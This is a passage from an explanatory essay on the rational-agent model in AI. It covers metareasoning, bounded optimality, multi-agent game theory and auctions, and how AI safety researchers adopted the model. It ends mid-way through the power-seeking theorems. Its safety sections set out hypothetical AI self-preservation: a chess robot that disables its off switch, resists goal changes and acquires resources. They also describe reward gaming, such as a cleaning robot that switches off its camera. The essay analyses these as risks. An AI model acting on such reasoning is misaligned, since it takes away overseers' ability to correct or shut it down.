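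value of S = E[U(best action after S) − U(current best action)] − time cost of S

The agent carries out the computation with the highest value, repeats this until no computation has a positive value, and then takes the action that looks best. The designer has to supply estimates of how much each computation is likely to change the agent's evaluation of its options.

Suppose a program rates move A at 50 and move B at 45. Examining B more closely will change its rating to 60 or 30, with equal probability. If the rating rises to 60, the program switches to B and gains 10. If it falls to 30, the program still plays A and gains nothing. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the computation is worthwhile if the time it takes reduces the value of the outcome by less than 5. If the new rating could only be 49 or 41, the benefit would be zero, because the program would play A in either case. This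 calculation applies the value of information to facts that the agent could work out for itself.

### The regress

Calculating the value of a computation also takes computation. A program that takes a second to decide whether to make a half-second calculation uses more time than it could save by skipping it. The program could first estimate whether the decision is worth making, but that estimate also takes time, and the same problem repeats without end.

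Good's definition has the same difficulty. It requires the best course of thought for each decision, and finding that course is often harder than making the decision. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) studies the problem in a very simple setting, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options that give rewards with unknown probabilities. Even there, choosing what to think about is so complex that the solutions are only approximate.

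Russell and Wefald stop the regress by estimating values with quick formulas that rely on two shortcuts. The program compares single computations, not sequences of them. It also evaluates each computation as though it had to act immediately afterwards, which they call the single-step assumption.

Evaluating only one examination at a time is short-sighted. Suppose again that A is rated 50 and B 45, and that the program can examine B twice, with each examination raising or lowering B's rating by 4 with equal probability. One examination can raise B to 49 at most, which is still below A, so the program assigns it no value and stops. Two examinations have a one-in-four chance of raising B to 53, a gain of 3 over A, so their expected benefit is 0.75. If the penalty for each examination is 0.1, the expected net benefit is 0.55, and the program should have continued.

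### Experiments with Othello

Russell and Wefald tested their theory on the board game Othello. A game program searches a tree of possible moves and replies, and uses an evaluation function to score the positions at the ends of the branches. The usual method, alpha-beta search, looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips branches that cannot affect the result. For example, if one reply already makes a move worse than the best alternative, the program skips the other replies to that move. Russell and Wefald's program, MGSS*, instead examined whichever position had the highest estimated value of computation.

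In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) report that MGSS* soundly beat an alpha-beta program that used the same evaluation function, while examining significantly fewer positions. They also show that the single-step assumption does not hold in general.

MGSS* had to examine all the moves from a position together. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), Russell described an improved version, MGSS2, that could examine them one at a time and estimate what the rest would probably show. If each of five unexamined replies has a 20% chance of spoiling a promising move, the chance that none of them does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. MGSS2 can use such estimates to decide whether the next reply is worth examining.

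Russell played MGSS2 against alpha-beta from randomly generated starting positions, with the two programs taking turns to play black. They again shared an evaluation function. He adjusted the cost of time so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as its opponent:

| Alpha-beta's search depth | Games won by MGSS2 | Games won by alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
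|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At depth 6, MGSS2 examined about one position for every 60 that alpha-beta did. But eight games are weak evidence of which program was stronger. If the two were equally good, MGSS2 would still have about a one in seven chance of winning at least six.

The count of positions also leaves out the time the program spends choosing them. In *Rational partial state-graph search*, Frank credits Russell and Wefald with the first principled rule for when to stop searching, but notes that their results for MGSS* don't show that it played better in a given amount of computing time. The running time of MGSS* also grew faster than the size of the tree. Eric Baum and Warren Smith later designed a method that avoided the single-step assumption. Alpha-beta remained the usual choice, and Logistello, an Othello program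 that became much stronger than any human player, relied on it.

### Bounded optimality

A designer can avoid the regress by optimizing the whole program instead of each decision. Russell and Subramanian call an agent bounded optimal if its program performs at least as well as any other program that its machine can run:

best program = the *l* that maximizes V(l, M, E), among all programs that run on M

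Here *M* is the machine, *E* is the set of environments the agent may face, with their probabilities, and *V* is the expected utility of what happens when the program runs. Time the program spends thinking, or deciding what to think about, automatically affects *V*, so the program need not justify each computation or reason about its own thinking at all. A machine with limited memory can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the highest *V*.

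Russell and Subramanian proved results for a simple kind of agent. It faces a series of separate problems and solves each with a single action. It has a collection of decision procedures with known running times and average qualities, and its program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time runs out, it takes the action recommended by the best procedure that has finished. The best program depends on the kind of time pressure:

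- With a known deadline, it is the single best procedure that can finish in time.
- With a fixed cost per second, it is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of its running time.
- With a deadline that arrives at random, it may be a sequence of procedures, and Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm for finding the best one.

For example, suppose a fast procedure takes one second and has a quality of 0.6, while a slow one takes five seconds and has a quality of 0.9. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, running only the fast procedure has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and running only the slow one has 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Running the fast one first and then the slow one gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. If the agent knew it had the full ten seconds, it should run only the slow one.

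They applied this to a simulated machine that reads postcodes and has to sort each letter before the next arrives. Forty neural networks were available, and the slower ones were more accurate. At the best rate of about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra hardware. Its advantage grew when the letters arrived less regularly, because a quick first answer meant the machine had to reject fewer letters.

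The designer doesn't need to know the procedures or their qualities in advance. If the agent learns procedures that are within 0.02 of the best possible for their running times and estimates their qualities to within 0.01, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04.

### Why it was hard to apply

These proofs depend on severe simplifications. They assume that the quality of a procedure doesn't depend on what earlier procedures found, and that one action doesn't affect the next problem. A taxi program meets neither condition, since its choice of lane now limits its turns later. The designer must also specify the machine, the range of environments and the utility function, and then search the possible programs. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory. The number of programs that fit in it has about 20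 million digits, and they don't claim to have found the best one.

The strict definition also depends on the exact machine, because a slightly faster chip may have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well in sufficiently complex environments as any rival on the original machine.

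This lets a designer build one program for many kinds of time pressure. The designer takes good programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and runs them in order. Suppose the deadline is seven seconds. By then, a machine four times as fast can do 28 seconds' worth of the original machine's work. The first four programs need only 15 seconds' worth in total, so the agent has an answer from the eight-second program. The same factor of four is enough for any deadline. However, the designer still has to find a good program for each fixed deadline, which is most of the difficulty in a complicated environment.

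Russell and Subramanian acknowledged that they had built only very simple agents and that strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to achieve for others. It is harder still for an agent that keeps learning, because the agent has to keep rewriting itself if its memory is too small to hold one program that works well throughout its life. They hoped that AI would become the study of bounded optimality, but admitted that the idea might prove inadequate. I think bounded optimality is the most satisfactory of the four definitions but the least helpful to an engineer, because it defines the best program without showing how to find it.

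Bounded optimality has also given psychologists a different standard for judging people. An essay published by Edge suggests that people may seem irrational partly because we compare them with an ideal that no real agent could reach. Deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. To test this idea, psychologists need independent evidence of what the brain can compute, because otherwise they could excuse almost any mistake as the best a limited brain can do.

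## What changes when several agents interact?

An agent can often treat other people and programs as part of its environment, like the weather, but this works badly when they are also trying to predict the agent. If two self-driving taxis approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, the best action for each depends on what the other will do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern founded it in the book that contains their theory of utility, and AI researchers began to apply it to groups of agents in the mid-1980s.

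### Agents with different goals

Research on groups of programs, known as distributed AI, began in the 1970s. Most of it was about how programs could divide a task, share data and avoid interfering with each other, since a group might finish sooner than a single program. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) pointed out in *Deals Among Rational Agents* that nearly all of this work gave the agents identical or compatible goals. They called this the benevolent agent assumption and dropped it in their own work.

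An automated secretary may have to arrange a meeting with someone else's secretary while representing its own employer's wishes. Even enemies can share interests. Two hostile vehicles, for example, may both benefit from avoiding a fight. Robots building a space station together may still come into conflict if fuel runs low.

Rosenschein and Genesereth described such encounters as games. A game consists of a set of players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff, or utility, that each player receives for every combination of strategies. For example, suppose programs A and B share a network link, and each can either send data at a moderate rate or flood the link:

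| | B is moderate | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| A is moderate | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A floods | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is moderate, A gets 5 by flooding and 3 by being moderate. If B floods, A gets 1 by flooding and 0 by being moderate. Flooding is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning that it is at least as good as any alternative whatever the other player does. The same is true for B, so both flood and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been moderate.

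This game is called the prisoner's dilemma. The outcome in which both flood is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, but the outcome may still be bad for everyone.

Rosenschein and Genesereth's solution was to let agents make binding deals. Each agent chooses a move and also lists the joint outcomes it would accept. If only one outcome is on both lists, both agents must carry it out. If several are, an arbiter picks one. If none are, the agents make the moves they chose.

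Program A can safely list its favourite outcome, in which it floods and B is moderate. But B will not list that outcome, because it would get 0 and can get at least 1 by flooding. If A lists nothing else, there will be no deal and A can expect only 1. Adding "both moderate" cannot leave A worse off and may bring it 3. The same reasoning applies to B, so "both moderate" is on both lists and becomes the deal.

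The deal works only if something enforces it. If A could promise to be moderate and then flood, flooding would still be its dominant strategy.

### When does it pay to lie?

Rosenschein then worked with Gilad Zlotkin on negotiation. They imagined several companies selling software personal assistants that have to deal with one another. Each company writes its own program, but the companies can meet beforehand to agree on the rules of negotiation. In *Rules of Encounter*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994) asked which rules would give the companies no reason to build programs that lie.

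The effects of interaction depend on the kind of problem, or domain. In a task-oriented domain, each agent has a list of jobs, and agents can exchange jobs without interfering with each other. In a state-oriented domain, one agent's actions can help or hinder another, as when two robots want the same blocks in different arrangements. In a worth-oriented domain, agents can also rate how good each outcome is, which gives them more ways to compromise. Most of Rosenschein and Zlotkin's results on lying are about task-oriented domains.

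The main example is two postmen who can exchange letters before they set out. A postman's gain from a deal is the distance he would have walked alone minus the distance he walks under the deal. The rule, which comes from Nash's theory of bargaining, is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains.

Suppose the post office is on a circular road eight units long. Postman 1 has a letter for a house one unit away in one direction and another for a house three units away in the other. Postman 2 has a letter for a house on the far side, four units away. Working alone, each would walk eight units. If both are honest, they toss a coin and the loser delivers everything, so each expects to walk four units.

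If Postman 1 hides the letter for the nearby house, he appears to have only a six-unit trip, so he can't reasonably agree to walk the whole circle. The only acceptable division of the declared letters gives both to Postman 2. Postman 1 then secretly delivers the hidden letter, walking two units instead of an expected four.

To remedy this, Rosenschein and Zlotkin replaced fixed divisions with a weighted lottery in which one postman delivers everything. If Postman 1 delivers everything with probability *p*, his apparent gain is 6 − 8*p* and Postman 2's is 8*p*. The product of these gains is greatest at *p* = 3/8. Postman 1 therefore has a 3/8 chance of walking eight units and a 5/8 chance of walking two to deliver the hidden letter, an average of 4.25 units, compared with four if he had been honest.

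An agent can also invent tasks. A postman might claim to have a letter for a distant house to get the route he prefers. Under the lottery, claiming more work gives him a greater chance of having to do everything. If he wins, he has to hand the other postman a letter that doesn't exist, so a large enough penalty would deter him. But he could write a real letter on the spot, which Rosenschein and Zlotkin call a decoy. A decoy for a house he passes anyway doesn't lengthen his own route, but it may add a detour to the combined one, which makes it less reasonable to ask him to deliver everything.

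Whether such lies can pay depends on how the costs of tasks combine:

| Type of domain | Example | Lies that can pay with fixed divisions | Lies that can pay with the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive: doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately | Letters on any road network, if postmen return to the post office | Hidden, invented and decoy tasks | Decoys, and invented tasks if there is no penalty |
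| Concave: an extra task never adds more to a longer list than to a shorter list contained in it | Database queries that share steps | Hidden, invented and decoy tasks | None |
| Modular: the combined cost is the sum of the separate costs, counting shared tasks once | Faxes, if only the connection costs money | Hidden tasks | None |

Designers who know their domain is concave can use this table to choose the lottery, and then they don't need to guard against lies about tasks. Rosenschein and Zlotkin found lying harder to prevent in state-oriented and worth-oriented domains, which include many of the conflicts that had led Rosenschein to drop the benevolent agent assumption.

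### The second-price auction

Mechanism design means choosing rules so that self-interested participants produce a desired result. Rosenschein and Zlotkin illustrated it with a telephone that collects bids from long-distance companies each time someone makes a call. Suppose three companies could accept no less than 18, 20 and 23 cents per minute, respectively.

If the lowest bidder wins and is paid what it bid, the first company has a reason to ask for more than 18 cents. It might bid 21 because it guesses that its rivals won't go below 22, and then lose to a bid of 20 even though its own cost was the lowest. Companies would also spend money on predicting each other's bids.

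In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed, the lowest bidder still wins but receives the second-lowest bid. To see why bidding honestly is then a dominant strategy, let *c* be the lowest price a company can accept and *m* the lowest bid from its rivals. The company wins if it bids below *m*, and it then receives *m* whatever it bid.

1. If *m* is above *c*, an honest bid wins and earns *m* − *c*. Any other winning bid earns the same, and a bid above *m* loses the call and earns nothing.
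2. If *m* is below *c*, an honest bid loses and earns nothing. Any other losing bid also earns nothing, and a bid below *m* wins the call at a loss of *c* − *m*.
3. If *m* equals *c*, the company earns nothing whether it wins or loses.

No other bid ever does better than *c*. The argument also works for an ordinary sale, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The dominant strategy there is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you.

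In the example, the customer pays 20 cents instead of 18, although the difference tends to shrink as more companies compete. The proof also applies only if each company acts alone. If the first two companies collude and the second bids 30 cents, the first still wins but now receives 23, and the two can share the extra 3 cents.

### Markets for programs

An auction for one telephone call doesn't help when many decisions are connected. Michael Wellman proposed using an economy of programs instead. *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (1993) describes his system, WALRAS, named after the economist Léon Walras. The designer specifies the goods, the agents that buy and sell them, and how the agents bid. WALRAS then looks for a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good and no agent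 would rather trade different amounts.

Each good has its own auction. An agent tells the auction how much it would buy or sell at every possible price, assuming all other prices stay the same. The auction finds the price that balances supply and demand and announces it. Agents affected by the new price revise their bids for other goods, and this continues until no agent has a reason to change its bids. An agent doesn't need to know who the other agents are or what they want, because the prices contain the information it needs.

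Wellman tested WALRAS on a small transport network with four locations. One shipper had to move ten units of cargo from location 1 to location 4, and another had to move ten units from 4 to 1. Each could divide its cargo between a direct route and a detour, and the two detours shared a link. The more cargo a link carried, the more each unit cost to move.

In the first version, the shippers divided the cost of the shared link in proportion to their use. Each settled on sending 2.86 units of cargo over it, at a cost of about 16 resource units per unit. But one more unit would have raised the link's total cost by about 28, because the rest of the cargo would have become more expensive too. Each shipper acted in its own interest and ignored the part of this increase that fell on the other. As a result, both used the link too much and ended up worse off, as happened with the flooded network.

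Wellman then added a carrier for each link, a program that sold transport and tried to maximize its profit. The carriers charged what an extra unit of cargo added to their total costs:

| | Shippers divide the cost | Carriers set the price |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the shared link | 16.3 | 22.1 |
| Cargo each shipper sends over it | 2.86 | 2.14 |
| Total cost of transport | 1,143 | 1,136 |
| Paid by the shippers | 1,143 | 1,514 |
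| Carriers' profit | 0 | 378 |

The second total is the lowest possible. The shippers paid more, but Wellman divided the carriers' profit equally among the shippers. WALRAS came within 10% of the best cargo movements after 36 rounds of bidding and within 1% after 72. In a third version, he added middlemen who bought transport on two connecting routes and sold it as a single journey. This version also found the best solution, and no agent had to deal with more than three goods.

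The improvement was only about 0.6%, on a problem that an existing algorithm could solve. Wellman presented the experiment as an illustration of the method. It shows that changing a market's structure can change the result as economic theory predicts.

However, WALRAS is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium only under some conditions, such as when raising the price of one good never reduces demand for another. Printers and ink don't meet this condition, because people buy less ink when printers become more expensive. Large economies of scale can also prevent an efficient equilibrium.

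The agents must also accept prices as given, but a large agent can gain by influencing prices. Wellman suggested using many small agents, or hiding information about the market so that a large agent can't exploit its position.

### Learning to play against an opponent

Q-learning, the method of learning from rewards described earlier, assumes that the agent's environment follows fixed probabilities. An opponent that is also learning breaks that assumption. Littman's 1994 paper *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* replaced the Markov decision process with a Markov game, in which the next state and the rewards depend on the actions of all the agents. Littman concentrated on two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

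In such games, the best policy may have to be random. Someone who always plays "rock" in rock, paper, scissors will lose to anyone who notices. Littman's standard was minimax, which means choosing the policy that does best against its toughest opponent.

Suppose an attacker can shoot left or right. She always scores if the defender covers the other side. If he covers the side she chooses, she never scores on the left but scores half the time on the right. Always shooting left guarantees her nothing, and always shooting right guarantees a 1/2 chance. If she shoots left with probability *p*, her chance of scoring is 1 − *p* when he covers the left and 0.5 + 0.5*p* when he covers the right. The two chances are equal at *p* = 1/3, which guarantees her a 2/3 chance.

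Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, makes this calculation in every state. It keeps an estimate *Q(s, a, o)* for each state *s*, action *a* and opponent's action *o*. The value of a state is the best result the agent can guarantee:

V(s) = max over π of [min over o of Σ π(a) × Q(s, a, o)]

Here π gives the probability of each action, and the sum is over the agent's actions. After each move, the agent updates its estimate as in ordinary Q-learning, except that it uses this guaranteed value for the new state instead of the value of the best action there.

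Littman tested the algorithm on a simple version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. On each turn, each player chooses to move in one of four directions or stand still, and the program carries out the two choices in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the other player gets the ball. A defender who guesses where the attacker will go can therefore block him indefinitely, unless the attacker sometimes acts at random.

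He trained four policies for a million steps each, using minimax-Q or ordinary Q-learning, against either a random player or a learner of the same kind. He then stopped their learning and tested them against a random player, a simple hand-written program, and a "challenger" that used Q-learning to find each policy's weaknesses. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won:

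| Policy | Against random player | Against hand-written program | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random player | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against itself | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random player | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, trained against itself | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The challengers' results are the most informative. Ordinary Q-learning produces a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and in this game every fixed attack has a perfect defence. One Q-learning policy had done very well against the hand-written program, but Littman thought its defence suited that opponent by luck. In theory, the minimax-Q policies should have won half their games against any challenger, but they fell short because a million steps were not enough to find the best policy.

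Critics later asked why the agents had to stop learning before the test, since an agent that kept learning could change its play whenever an opponent began to exploit it. Littman had already argued that a devious opponent could teach such an agent bad habits and then exploit them. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he agrees that separating training from testing is awkward, but still thinks it reasonable to want a finished policy that is hard to exploit. He also accepts that an uncooperative training opponent can keep the agent from seeing much of the game, which leaves it unprepared for the rest.

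### Limits and replies

A game can have several equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium gives no way to choose among them. Suppose two programs, A and B, each choose one of two data formats. If both choose the first, A gets 2 and B gets 1. If both choose the second, A gets 1 and B gets 2. If they choose different formats, both get nothing. Choosing the same format is an equilibrium in either case, but if each program chooses the format it prefers, they end up with different formats and get nothing.

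Rosenschein and Genesereth proposed letting one agent offer the other a package, such as a coin toss between the two formats, which the other must accept or reject as a whole. The coin toss gives each agent an expected payoff of 1.5. When the agents have no preference between the equilibria, they only need a shared rule, such as letting the agent whose name comes first in the alphabet go first. Both methods require the agents to communicate or to agree on a rule beforehand.

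Zero-sum games avoid this problem because all their equilibria give a player the same expected payoff, so minimax-Q has a single value to learn for each state. In other games, different equilibria can give different values. Littman had expected to extend his method to these games soon, but after several more papers on the subject, he doubts that the general problem can be "meaningfully solved".

Computing an equilibrium can also take too long. Minimax-Q has to solve an optimization problem after every move. Littman suggested that approximate solutions might be good enough, and that the program could save time by starting from its previous solution, since the problem changes little from one move to the next. Turn-taking games such as backgammon don't need this calculation because they always have a best policy that doesn't choose moves at random.

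The problem gets harder with more players. In Littman's soccer game, two players with five actions each have 25 combinations of actions in each state, but ten such players would have nearly ten million. Wellman's markets avoid listing these combinations because each agent responds only to prices. Computing time seemed to depend much more on the number of goods than on the number of agents, but Wellman had no exact result.

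Game theorists usually assume that all players are rational, which is risky when the opponent is someone else's untested program. Rosenschein and Genesereth therefore analysed what an agent could conclude under weaker assumptions. For example, if one action yields a payoff of at least 2 whatever the opponent does and another yields at most 1, the agent should choose the first even against a random or malicious opponent, although few decisions are this simple.

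An agent with a dominant strategy also doesn't need to assume that its opponents are rational. In the second-price auction, an honest bid is best whether the rival bids come from careful calculation or a programming error. Minimax gives a guarantee in zero-sum games that lack a dominant strategy, but an agent using it may miss chances to exploit a weak opponent. In the soccer experiment, the Q-learning policy that had trained against the random player won about 11,200 games against it in 100,000 steps. The minimax-Q policy with the same training won about 6,500, because it had learned to guard against a much better player.

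By 2003 the standard textbook covered these ideas. Besides the sections on game theory and mechanism design, Russell and Norvig's second edition has more material on planning with several agents, according to the list of changes that the bookseller Powell's reproduces.

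## Why did AI safety researchers adopt the rational-agent model?

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing harm. In the early 2000s the few people doing this work worried mainly about machines far more capable than any that existed, so they had nothing to experiment on. People had worried about such machines before the rational-agent model existed, but the model let researchers reason from a machine's goal to its likely behaviour without knowing how anyone would build it.

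### Wiener's war machine

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, imagined a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning don't match what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the country's survival to win "a nominal victory on points". He compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns.

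Arthur Samuel, whose program had learned to play checkers, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out people's instructions. This answers a fear of rebellious machines, but Wiener described a machine that perfectly follows faulty instructions.

Decades before the agent textbooks, Wiener distinguished the score a machine pursues from the result its owner wants. Later researchers may have reached the same idea independently. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences"*, notes how much his warning overlaps with the forum's own discussions of AI risk.

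### AIXI

Decision theory gives the best action for an agent that knows the probabilities in its environment. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to make predictions without knowing those probabilities. Around 2000, Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined the two into a theoretical agent called AIXI.

AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its environment. It discards the programs that contradict its percepts so far, and gives each of the others a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then follows the best policy:

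best policy = the π that maximizes Σ 2^(−length of q) × reward(q, π)

The sum is over the remaining programs *q*, and *reward(q, π)* is the total future reward if *q* is the true environment and the agent follows policy π. The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule "add two", which gives 10 next. It also fits the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which gives 58. If the first rule takes 20 bits to write as a program and the second takes 40, AIXI gives the first about a million times as much weight.

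Most parts of Hutter's model are familiar from the 1990s: an agent that exchanges actions and percepts with an environment, Bayesian belief and expected reward. But he dropped the Markov assumption, so the best action may depend on the agent's whole history.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute the sum. Hutter also described a version limited to programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps. Each action takes this version time on the order of *t* × 2ˡ, and a limit of 100 bits already allows about 10³⁰ programs. Hutter later acknowledged in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a review, that AIXI is closer to a definition than to an algorithm. AIXI is the perfect rationality that Russell and Subramanian had set aside as unachievable, extended to an agent that starts out knowing almost nothing.

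### A formula for intelligence

If AIXI is the ideal, other agents can be ranked below it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent and μ is an environment. *V(π, μ)* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, from 0 to 1. *K(μ)* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum is over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

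Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits. Their weights are 0.25, 0.125 and about 0.001. A specialist that scores 1 in the most complex environment and 0 in the others gets a weighted total of about 0.001. A simple learner that scores 0.6 and 0.4 in the two easier environments and 0 in the hardest gets 0.20. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter ranked the chess computer Deep Blue below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward. They were unsure how well a human would score, since much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses.

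The formula can't be computed exactly either, and it depends on the programming language used to measure length. Legg and Hutter expected the choice of language to matter little, as long as it was reasonable. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an unfortunate choice can make even AIXI behave badly, which weakens the claim that the measure is objective. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight.

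The formula measures how well an agent obtains reward but places no condition on what the reward is for, and this omission was the important feature for safety researchers.

### From friendly AI to basic drives

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an institute for research on advanced AI in 2000, tried to design a safe goal system in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He used the structure of expected utility, in which a subgoal is desirable only to the extent that it is likely to serve a higher goal. The machine would also use Bayesian reasoning to treat its programmers' statements as evidence about what its highest goal should be, so it could learn that they had described the goal badly.

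Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no more games. It also has reasons to acquire more computers, improve its own program and stop anyone from changing its goal.

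Omohundro relied on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to claim that such systems will come to maximize expected utility. He added that they could modify themselves. Unlike AIXI, which stands outside the world it acts on, the chess robot can act on its own program and power supply because they are part of the world.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same instrumental goals, which they want as a means to something else. Both theses use decision theory's separation of beliefs from utilities. A designer can replace the utilities in the expected-utility formula and leave the rest of the agent unchanged.

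The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that harmful goals are likely or that engineers could easily install a goal of their choice. Some philosophers reject it because they think a sufficiently rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom avoids much of this dispute by using "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Someone can accept that a machine could have this skill without moral motivation and still deny that such a machine would be fully rational.

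*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, applied similar ideas to ordinary machine learning. It defines an accident as a case where designers had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but their system produced harmful and unexpected results. The paper's main example is an office cleaning robot. Like Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner, it can score well without doing its job, for instance by switching off its camera so that it sees no mess. The paper took reinforcement learning and the gap between a reward and the designer's intention from the 1990s framework. Engineers could begin experiments at once, without a theorem about superintelligent machines.

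*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original paper's problems with real cases and argues that the technical categories miss important parts of what went wrong, including the social setting in which people used the systems.

### Why the model was attractive

The rational-agent model lets researchers vary an agent's ability and its goal separately. It also covers designs that don't exist yet. Omohundro said his argument applied whether a system used neural networks, logical proofs or simulated evolution, as long as it chose actions likely to achieve its goal.

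The third attraction was precision. If *V* is the stated objective and *U* the intended one, the cost of the difference between them is:

loss = U(best action by U) − U(best action by V)

Suppose that a hospital wants healthy patients but tells a scheduling program to minimize the average wait:

| Schedule | Average wait in minutes | Patients' health (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Most urgent cases first | 40 | 90 |
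| Quickest cases first | 25 | 70 |
| Turn away difficult cases | 10 | 30 |

A program that can only reorder the queue will choose the second schedule, for a loss of 20. A more capable program that also controls admissions will choose the third, for a loss of 60. Both programs have the same objective, so a tolerable mistake in the objective can become serious when the program is more capable.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé argues that expected utility theory restricts AI to narrow applications, which he calls "small worlds", and that aligning AI with human values may be less urgent there. That restriction is a good reason not to treat the theory as a description of a working program. It is less damaging to Omohundro's argument, which requires only that a system predict some effects of its actions and choose accordingly.

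### From different goals to the same behaviour

The argument that capable agents will seek resources and resist shutdown can be set out as five premises:

1. Some advanced AI systems will be agents that choose actions for their expected effect on a goal, with coherent preferences about the results.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from what their designers intended.
3. For most such goals, an agent can achieve more if it keeps running, keeps its goal and has more resources.
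4. The systems will be capable enough to see this and to act on it.
5. Neither their goals nor the risks of being caught will give them a stronger reason to leave things alone.

If all five are true, some systems will resist shutdown and compete with people for resources, even though nobody gave them a goal of survival or conquest.

Suppose a chess robot wins six games a day and its owners plan to turn it off tonight. It can spend an hour disabling the switch, winning one fewer game today, and then run for another 100 days. If its utility is the number of games it ever wins, disabling the switch is worth 5 + 600 = 605 and doing nothing is worth 6. Even a 1% chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile, since 5 + 0.01 × 600 = 11. But if only today's wins count, disabling the switch is worth 5 and doing nothing is worth 6, so the robot leaves the switch alone. The third premise therefore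 depends on goals that extend beyond the moment of shutdown.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) applies the same reasoning to an agent's goals. A robot that wants to play good chess should resist a change of goal that would make it play less. Omohundro recognised exceptions, such as an agent that might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and let others see it, because a credible threat protects its other goals.

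### The power-seeking theorems

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples, and critics suspected them of attributing human ambitions to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) replaced the examples with proofs about Markov decision processes.

They start with an environment that has states and actions but no rewards, and ask which actions are optimal under different reward functions. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from then on:

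power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here *V(s)* is the state's value, γ is the discount factor, *R(s)* is the immediate reward for being in that state, and the average is over reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can move in one step to any of *n* states, including its current one, and stay there, its power is the average of the highest of *n* random numbers, or *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 2/3 for two states and 0.9 for nine.

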